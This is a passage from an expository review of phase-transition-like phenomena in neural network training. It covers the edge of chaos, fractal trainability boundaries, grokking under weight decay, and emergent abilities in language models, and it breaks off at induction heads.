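Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated where the boundary lies in very wide networks with random weights. Each weight has variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in a layer. Every unit applies a function φ, such as tanh, to its input, which multiplies a small difference by the slope φ′ at that point. A unit in the next layer then adds up N such differences, each multiplied by a random weight. On average, one layer multiplies the squared difference by

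χ₁ = σ_w² × (average of φ′²)

The network is ordered if χ₁ is below 1 and chaotic if it is above 1. Because χ₁ applies to the squared difference, the factors 0.95 and 1.05 correspond to χ₁ ≈ 0.90 and 1.10.

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else, so the critical value of σ_w² is 1 if the units have no biases (constants added to their inputs). Random biases push the units towards the flatter parts of tanh, so the weights have to be larger to compensate. At a bias variance of 0.09, the critical value is 1.95. The choice of function can also serve as the control parameter. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) studies networks that combine tanh with another function, Swish. These networks are ordered when tanh dominates and chaotic when Swish does.

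This is a phase transition in nearly the sense physicists use. The order parameter is the correlation between two inputs after they pass through many layers. It is 1 throughout the ordered phase and falls gradually from 1 beyond the boundary, so the transition is continuous. The transition is exact only for infinitely wide and deep networks.

The boundary matters for training because gradient descent relies on slopes that travel backwards through the same layers. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that each layer also multiplies the squared size of these slopes by χ₁. In the ordered phase the slopes shrink to almost nothing before they reach the early layers, and in the chaotic phase they explode. In the ordered phase, information can typically cross −1/ln χ₁ layers, which is about 10 at χ₁ = 0.90 and about 100 at χ₁ = 0.99. When they trained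 networks of many depths on images, training succeeded only if the network was not much deeper than this kind of limit. A shallow network can therefore train from a wide range of initial weight variances, while a very deep one has to start close to the boundary.

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) reports training plain image networks with 10,000 layers by starting their weights at the boundary. Most modern networks rely on components that rescale the signals or carry them past a layer unchanged, which makes the initial variance less critical. Even a small amount of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removes the sharp transition. Two copies of the same input then pass through different sets of units, so their correlation is below 1 at every weight variance.

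The boundary also moves in networks of realistic width. Caesar (2026) explains why in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. If each layer multiplies the squared difference by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks stays the same. But the squared difference falls in a typical network, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, while a few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the average up. To keep the difference constant in a typical network, σ_w² therefore has to be slightly larger than its infinite-width value, by about 8/N for tanh at a bias variance of 0.05.

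That correction is small, but its effect grows with depth. In networks with 64 units per layer, the measured shift in σ_w² was 0.14. The median squared slope 96 layers before the output was 8% of its value at the output at the uncorrected boundary, and 83% at the corrected boundary. Caesar also explains why earlier studies disagreed about the shift. Some calculated the average over networks, which a few unusual networks dominate, while simulations showed typical behaviour.

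### Mapping where training fails

The formulas for 2/λ and χ₁ describe smooth boundaries, but the boundary between successful and failed training can be much more intricate. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped it for a 272-weight network with one hidden layer of 16 units. He gave the two layers separate learning rates. For each map, he trained the network at every combination on a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, always from the same initial weights and with the same data. He zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

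New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude, which makes the boundary a fractal. Near such a boundary there is no single critical learning rate, because a tiny increase can make training fail and a further tiny increase can make it succeed again. The result held in six conditions, including different functions φ, small random batches and a single training example.

A perfect parabola has a simple boundary at 2/λ, so the boundary's intricacy must come from the shape of the loss. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple loss curves. The boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make parts of the curve bend downwards.

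Sohl-Dickstein points out that he chose the regions by hand and that some parts of the boundary cannot be fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, for example, only the last layer learns, and its training follows a known formula. The maps also show a single set of initial weights, so we cannot tell from them how far the boundary moves between random seeds.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the exercise with a small language model of 95,973 parameters trained on Shakespeare. One axis was the learning rate of the attention layers and the other was that of all remaining layers. The maps again showed similar patterns at every magnification, with fractal dimensions between about 1.54 and 1.98. (A smooth line has dimension 1, and a line so crooked that it fills the plane has dimension 2.)

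This is weaker evidence than the original maps. Random speckle would also produce a dimension close to 2. A run counted as successful only if its final loss was below 40% of its initial loss and fairly steady, so some neighbouring points may have been classified differently only because they fell just on either side of that cutoff.

On a coarser scale, the regions of success and failure look more like phases. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, varied the learning rate divided by the batch size, which acts like a temperature, and the variance of the initial weights. They trained 100 small networks at each combination, each to imitate a different teacher network, and adjusted only the middle of three sets of weights. Three regions appeared:

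| Region | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | low temperature, small initial weights | the network learns the task |
| Jammed | low temperature, large initial weights | weights barely move towards the solution |
| High-temperature | high temperature, any initial weights | random fluctuations prevent learning |

Jamming occurs because large weights push the units to the ends of tanh, where the slope is almost zero, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. With the smallest initial weights, the final loss rose rapidly when the ratio of learning rate to batch size was near 1. The paper recommends settings just below this rise, where training is fast and still converges.

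The ratio doubled from one point to the next, so the experiment cannot show whether the rise is a sharp transition or a crossover. The batch size was always 4, so only the learning rate changed along this axis. The rise could therefore come partly from steps that are too long, as in the parabola, and not only from noise. Park and colleagues note that wider networks might have sharper boundaries, but they did not test this.

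### Small changes that the loss does not show

Developers notice all these failures quickly because the loss explodes, stalls or ends up too high, and the outputs are often visibly wrong. One of Torkamandi's failed models continued "To be or not to be" with random characters. A developer can stop such a run and lower the learning rate. Other changes are harder to notice because the loss still looks normal.

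In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing even a single weight at the start led the copies to different solutions, although their accuracy was similar on both training and test data.

They blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss rose in between, so the networks had ended in different valleys. The rise remained after they reordered the units to match, so the networks did not differ merely in the order of their units. Their internal activity also differed.

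The same small change had much less effect when it was made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a change about a tenth as large as the initial weights to separate the copies. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches and using a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive, but even the two most helpful of these together did not remove the effect of a small change made at the very start.

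Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with changes of size 10⁻⁷. In one image network, changes before about step 2,500 led to different valleys and different answers on test images, while later changes had little effect. In another network, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500. The researchers describe this as a transition from chaotic to stable training. But the transition happens during a run with fixed settings, and Kwok and colleagues found that stability kept increasing throughout training, which suggests a gradual change.

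It is also unclear whether early training is chaotic in the strict sense, which requires small differences to grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between their runs and did not find it. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports exponential growth in simpler networks, but only for a certain range of learning rates. Its estimates are averages over 50 sets of initial weights, with five slightly altered copies of each.

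Pre-trained networks are usually far less sensitive to small changes than randomly initialised ones. However, Kwok and colleagues found that longer pre-training sometimes made language models more sensitive to such changes during later training on a narrower task.

Two networks that each mislabel 8% of test images could make the same mistakes or disagree on up to 16% of the images. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that separately trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Loss and average accuracy don't measure this disagreement, so a developer would have to compare the networks' answers one by one to see it.

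## Grokking: how weight decay decides whether a network generalises

On some tasks, the amount of weight decay determines whether a network learns the rule behind its training data or only memorises the answers. It also affects how long the network takes to learn the rule.

The standard example is modular addition, the clock-like task that Bi and colleagues used. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 96 + 3 = 2. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), then at OpenAI, did this in *Grokking* with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network soon fitted the half of the sums it was trained on perfectly but did badly on the other half. Much later, when further training seemed pointless, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. They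 called this delayed generalisation grokking.

### From stored answers to a rule

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside the network during the delay. They trained a transformer with one attention layer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, using a weight decay of 1. Test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs, and runs with five different seeds all showed the delay.

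The trained network adds numbers by adding angles on a circle. It converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Its middle layers then combine these values for the two inputs with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. Removing any one of these five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

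Knowing the five frequencies, they could look for them at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did with only these frequencies, which shows how far the general circuit has developed. They also measured how well it did on the training data without them, which shows how much it still relies on memory. Three stages emerged:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network fits the training sums without using the five frequencies.
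- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test loss both stay flat, but the network's training answers depend more and more on the five frequencies. The sum of its squared weights falls.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised solution disappears, the squared weights fall sharply, and the test loss suddenly drops.

Weight decay drives this process because the circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Once both solutions fit the data, their losses are nearly equal, but the circuit has a smaller weight penalty. Test accuracy stays low in the meantime, presumably because the stored answers still distort the scores for unseen sums. Accuracy depends only on whether the top-scoring answer is right, so the circuit can improve without raising accuracy while the stored answers still outweigh it.

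The circuit is therefore largely complete before test accuracy jumps. Less weight decay made the delay longer. With no weight decay and no other regularisation (methods such as dropout that discourage memorising), these networks did not generalise at all.

### Four possible outcomes

Grokking is one of four outcomes that Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, mapped across different settings. They defined them by whether and when accuracy passes 90%:

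| Outcome | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Most of Liu and colleagues' maps come from a simplified network that learns a position for each number and uses a decoder to turn the sum of two positions into an answer. They varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. With a high learning rate, the network memorised if weight decay was weak and ended in confusion if it was strong. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, so they regard it as a symptom of badly chosen hyperparameters. In a transformer, they eliminated the delay with heavy dropout, and the network generalised in under 1,000 steps.

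Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, drew similar maps for a harder task, computing x^y modulo 1,997. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay, and drew a separate map for each of several ranges of x and y. As the range grew from 97 numbers to 1,997, and the training set grew with it, memorisation disappeared from the maps and comprehension took up more of them. None of these maps showed grokking. When they made the task easier by reducing the modulus to 997, grokking appeared at three intermediate ranges.

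So the same sweep of weight decay can include grokking or miss it, depending on the task. The maps are less informative about where the boundaries lie, because each cell represents at most one run, and all the runs on a map share one seed and one set of initial weights. To save time, the researchers also labelled some cells as confusion without training a network, if two neighbouring runs with weaker weight decay had already failed.

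### Ten runs at each weight decay

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) varied only weight decay, with ten seeds at each value. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the sums modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001, and counted a run as successful when test accuracy passed 99%. The last two columns of the table give the average sum of squared weights when the network had memorised the training data, and after it had generalised or, if it never did, at the end of the run.

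| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to generalise | Squared weights at memorisation | Squared weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
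| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

No networks generalise with a weight decay of 0.01, all do at 0.1 and 1.0, and none do at 5.0, where weight decay is too strong for them even to memorise the training data.

The grid is coarse and locates the lower change only to within a tenfold range. Ten runs per setting also leave some uncertainty about each success rate. If the true rate at some setting were 26%, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the ten runs would generalise.

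The zero at 0.01 has a more serious problem, because Truong and colleagues report those runs only up to 15,000 steps. At 0.1, where weight decay is ten times stronger, the average run needed 12,700 steps, so the runs at 0.01 may have needed more time.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, located the lower boundary more precisely, using a four-layer transformer on the same task. A curve fitted to 210 runs of equal length puts it at a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Estimates for other kinds of network ranged from 0.0144 to 0.0511. The upper boundary was higher than for the one-layer networks. At a weight decay of 2.0, where most of those networks failed, Verma's transformer generalised faster than at any lower value, and it broke down only at 10.

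Generalisation was not always permanent. Verma continued 20 runs, with weight decays from 0.1 to 2.0, to 20,000 epochs, and four of them lost the accuracy they had gained.

### A formula for the delay

Truong and colleagues propose that the delay is the time weight decay needs to shrink the large weights of the memorised solution to the smaller ones of the general solution. Shrinking by a fixed percentage at each step is exponential decay, so the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio:

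delay ≈ C / (ηλ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and V_mem and V_post are the sums of squared weights at memorisation and after generalisation. The constant C depends on the training method. In the main experiments, the sum of squared weights shrank by about 1.41·ηλ per step, which makes C about 0.71.

For a weight decay of 0.1, the formula predicts a delay of about 13,700 steps, and the measured delay was about 12,100. For 0.01, if the weights have to shrink to the same final size, it predicts more than 140,000 steps, nearly ten times the length of the reported runs. The squared weights at 0.01 should have fallen from 14,686 to about 11,900 after 15,000 steps, and the measured value was 11,877, so those networks seem to have been on their way to generalising when the runs ended. At 0.001, the weights had grown slightly, so the table doesn't suggest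 the same for those networks.

The formula describes the effect of weight decay fairly well. It predicts that lowering weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes the delay 8.5 times as long, and the measured delay became about 12 times as long. The formula is much less accurate for the learning rate. When the researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, the time to generalise grew 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000, instead of the predicted 20-fold or so. One of the five runs at the lowest rate did not generalise.

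The paper's theoretical claims go further than these measurements. It presents the formula as a law derived from first principles, with matching upper and lower bounds, and also claims to prove that no delay can occur unless the weights are larger at memorisation than after generalisation. There are several reasons for caution:

- The formula needs V_mem and V_post, which the theory does not supply. They have to come from measurements of the network.
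- The proof treats the network as approximately linear. The paper's own sufficient condition for this calls for a width far above 2,000, while the networks were 128 units wide. The authors argue that the close fit to exponential decay shows the approximation holds anyway.
- The proof starts from plain gradient descent, which failed to memorise the training data in all five test runs. The successful runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the slope of the loss.
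- At a weight decay of 2.0, three networks generalised very late, although the average squared weights were practically the same before and after (599 and 602). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a delay requires a difference in size.

The paper's explanation of the factor 1.41 is also doubtful. It compares the measured shrinkage with ηλ and concludes that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage. But weight decay alone would multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the squared weights would shrink by about 2ηλ. The measured figure is only 1.41ηλ, so the rest of the training process slows the shrinkage down.

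*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) independently supports the formula's basic form. It studies linear models trained by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. In these models, some changes to the weights affect predictions on new inputs but not on the training data. These changes leave the training loss the same, so only weight decay moves the weights in those directions, and the time this takes is inversely proportional to ηλ. In a test on modular addition, the measured delay was almost exactly proportional to the predicted one. Kim notes that this does not explain grokking that occurs without weight decay, or why test accuracy jumps so abruptly.

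### When rounding error stops learning

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) give a different reason why networks without regularisation often fail to generalise. They trace some of these failures to rounding error in the softmax, the function that turns the network's final scores into probabilities.

Once a network answers all the training questions correctly, it can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its scores, which changes none of its answers. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one leads by a gap g. The softmax gives it a probability of

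1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. As a result, once the gap g exceeds about 17, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the slope that guides learning vanishes. If this happens across the training set before the network has found the general solution, the network keeps the memorised one. In 64-bit arithmetic, this doesn't happen until g reaches about 37.

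Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that avoids this rounding error, and their networks then generalised without regularisation. Numerical precision alone can therefore decide whether a network generalises, although developers usually choose it for speed and memory. The result also suggests that weight decay has a second role in these tasks, keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue.

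### Is weight decay the cause?

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that grokking does not require weight decay, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has one weak input that determines the label and many random inputs unrelated to it. The network multiplies the informative input by the product of two weights, u·v, and each random input by a single weight. It quickly fits much of the training data using chance patterns in the random inputs. The product u·v starts small and grows slowly because the informative input is weak, so test accuracy rises much later. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the informative input.

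In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay, the opposite of its effect in modular addition, and above a certain level it prevents the network from ever reaching the target accuracy. For one experiment with 400 examples and 360 random inputs, the theory predicts that this level is about 0.00017 for a target of 95%. As predicted, the network did not reach that target with a weight decay of 0.001. The final contribution of the informative input falls linearly to zero as weight decay rises, the same continuous transition as in the two-layer product of weights.

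The proof shows that slow learning of a useful feature is enough to cause grokking, but not that this is the cause in modular addition. In the simple model, the useful feature is already one of the inputs, whereas in modular addition the network has to learn the circular arrangement of numbers.

Tian and colleagues emphasise the data instead. They compare the weights that give a low loss on the training sums with those that give a low loss on the test sums. If the two sets overlap only partly, a network can enter the first set and drift through it for a long time before reaching the overlap. In their view this mismatch is the root cause of grokking, while weight decay and the learning rate only affect the path the network takes. This explanation partly restates what grokking is, since a network that has memorised without generalising is by definition in the first set but not the second.

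Because a + b = b + a, a random split often puts a sum in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Tian and colleagues kept each mirrored pair in the same set, without changing the size of the training set or any hyperparameter. Test accuracy then stayed low in all ten runs, each with a different seed and split. Grokking returned when they allowed 40% of the pairs to be separated.

Whether the network groks seems to depend on how many different sums it sees, counting a + b and b + a as the same sum. The threshold lay between 64% and 70% of all different sums with random splits, and between 65% and 68% with controlled splits. It probably depends on regularisation as well. These runs used dropout but no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network, which had a different modulus and architecture, generalised with a weight decay of 1 after seeing only about 51% of the different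 sums.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the data determine whether the network can learn the rule, and some slow process determines how long it takes. In modular addition with a standard softmax, there is good evidence that this process is the shrinking of weights, but other tasks can have other slow processes. The experiments on rounding error show that regularisation is not strictly necessary even in modular addition.

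### Does grokking deserve the name phase transition?

The term "phase transition" fits poorly within a single run, because no setting changes during the run and the jump in test accuracy follows thousands of epochs of steady change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual. Gning and Dohmatob cite work by Levi and colleagues (2024) on a linear model, in which accuracy rose sharply because of how the researchers scored it, although the model had not found a new solution.

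Grokking in these experiments looks much more like a steady drift than like the escapes from a metastable state that Ersoy and Wiesner produced in their small network. Noise triggers such escapes at random moments, so the standard deviation of the waiting times should be about equal to their mean. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, the time to generalise at a weight decay of 0.1 had a standard deviation of only 10% of its mean. The late successes at a weight decay of 2.0 could be chance escapes, but three runs are too few to tell.

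Across settings, the lower boundary in weight decay depends on how long the researchers train the network. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, doubling the number of steps halves the weight decay the network needs, so the boundary moves towards zero as training gets longer. A critical value in the physicist's sense would settle at a fixed point. The line between grokking and comprehension is also a convention. In a separate set of ten runs by Truong and colleagues at a weight decay of 1.0, three had delays of 800 steps, so they would count as comprehension under the 1,000-step rule.

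The upper boundary is a better candidate, because a network's failure to fit even its training data resembles the collapse of linear networks under a heavy penalty. But the ten-seed sweep used only one size of network, so it cannot show whether this boundary sharpens as networks grow.

The case for a phase transition is strongest for the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues calculated that training data with less than about 40% of the possible sums usually do not determine the regular arrangement of numbers that their simplified network needs to generalise. Training longer cannot supply the missing information. The transition that Bi and colleagues found near the same fraction, which sharpened as the task grew, fits this calculation.

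## Sudden capabilities as models grow

As a language model grows, its average loss on ordinary text falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on individual tasks, however, can improve abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called such abilities emergent and described their appearance as a phase transition.

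On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or the training objective was the cause. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance without a major change in design, so the main obstacle seems to have been scale.

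On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recount in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. The largest model was 13 times the size of the next largest, and accuracy could have risen suddenly or gradually between those sizes. Each model family also had only one model of each size, so the effect of size can't be separated from chance.

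The critical size also differed between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks at which the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models failed, perhaps because it had better training data. Model size is therefore only one of several control parameters. That alone does not rule out a phase transition, since the boiling point of water also depends on pressure.

### How scoring can create a jump

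Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L. For an answer of 50 tokens:

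| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers without any mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 1 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |

From the first row to the last, the number of wrong tokens falls to a tenth, while the share of perfect answers rises more than a hundredfold. Small tests exaggerate the contrast because a model that gets 0.5% of answers right has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

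The formula also gives the width of such a jump. If ℓ is the average loss per token, then p = e^(−ℓ) and the score is e^(−Lℓ). For the score to rise from 1% to 50%, ℓ has to fall 6.6-fold, whatever the length of the answer. If ℓ halved with every fourfold increase in model size, this would take a 44-fold increase in size. Longer answers would move the rise to larger models but would not make it sharper, so it is a crossover.

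Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew. When the researchers instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

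They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Jason Wei had listed as emergent appeared under one of two scores, either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. BIG-Bench often applies several scores to one test, so the high share is not just a result of most tests using only those two. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scores ever showed a jump.

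Researchers have also created sudden jumps in measured ability deliberately. They tested small networks that compress and rebuild images, and the errors shrank steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI suggested that the finding might end worries that larger models will be unpredictable. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think it fully refuted the idea of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported abilities are mirages, and say that language models may still have emergent ones.

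A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter in practice. A computer program with one wrong character may not run, so its user cares about the last column of the table. But such a jump is easier to foresee, because a developer who tracks p can estimate where p^50 will start to rise.

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their scores stayed flat. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also appeared suddenly on multiple-choice tests, where the model does not have to get a long answer right token by token.

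### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and they wanted to know whether two such models would have the same abilities.

In one study, models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested at regular intervals on 12 benchmarks. At the same loss, models of different sizes had nearly the same scores. On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, the scores were no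 better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token, and then began to climb.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is approximately

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss falls below 2.2 when N exceeds N₀/(2.2 − L∞)^(1/α). More training text lowers the loss and so moves this critical size, which helps to explain why abilities appear at different sizes in different families.

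To rule out an effect of the scoring method, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold, and so did the Brier score after they accounted for the score expected from guessing.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% averages 0.75. Both give the same probabilities for every question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the probabilities have become less extreme. On both benchmarks, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

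Schaeffer and colleagues showed that LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tests disappear when performance is measured with the Brier score, which is continuous. Du and colleagues reply that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on those tests. Their reply depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score.

The evidence for the threshold comes from only three training runs, one at each size. The team also trained 28 smaller models, but none rose clearly above chance on the four benchmarks, so they do not help locate the threshold. The team did not try continuous scores on the mathematics problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

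The scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the graph has a kink rather than a jump, as at a continuous transition. A forecast based on the flat part of the curve would still miss the climb.

### Two outcomes from the same recipe

Everything so far compares single runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random seed. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. The researchers varied the number of layers in one series and the number of attention heads (separate attention patterns) per layer in the other.

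At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose that failed training runs score 5% and successful ones 85%, and that a larger network raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 37% to 53%, while the median score jumps from 5% to 85%. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability. The chance of the reverse is 16%, and the chance of no change is 48%.

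Zhao and colleagues show this with a second task, counting, for which they trained models from 250 random seeds at each size. Plotted against model size, performance rose abruptly in the runs with seed 93 and nearly in a straight line in those with seed 205. Using the same seed at each size does not make the runs comparable, because networks of different sizes turn the same random numbers into unrelated starting weights, so each point on the curve is in effect a separate random draw.

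Exact-match scoring could have created the two groups, so the networks were also compared on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over all answers. The two groups were still there, so the split reflects a difference between the networks themselves.

The addition task also required a minimum network size. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in the other, and success became the most common result only in larger networks. The experiment cannot show how sharp this threshold is, because layers and heads come in whole numbers. Going from two layers to three adds 50% to the depth, and going from one head to two doubles the width.

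In the counting task, the average score fell and then rose again as the networks became wider. The runs that scored above 50% kept getting better with width, so the average dipped because a smaller proportion of runs scored that high.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. For the model with 500 million parameters, they did this 80 times for each mixture:

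| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Result across 80 reinitialisations |
|---|---|
| 5% | most runs near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| above 20% | all runs at about 25% or more |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the runs near zero were failing to answer in the required format. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the test questions, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group (p < 0.001). The training loss did not split this way, so a developer watching that curve would not notice the difference.

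The two groups therefore differ mostly in how they handle the multiple-choice format, and less in knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the model with 1.5 billion parameters had no failing group. But it went through the training data five times and the smaller model only twice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. For the other mixtures, the larger model had only 20 seeds.

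In a third task, on grammar, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler rule of moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

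Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70% on test sentences that distinguished the two rules, and mostly followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but some of them followed the wrong rule, which also gives nearly perfect results on ordinary test sentences.

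These splits resemble those expected near a first-order transition in a finite system, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the range of settings that produce both outcomes narrows as the system grows.

### Induction heads and the learning of attention patterns

One of the best-known sudden changes inside language models is the appearance of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains "atten" followed by "tion", and "atten" appears again, these heads make the model predict "tion". This is a basic form of in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt without changing the weights.

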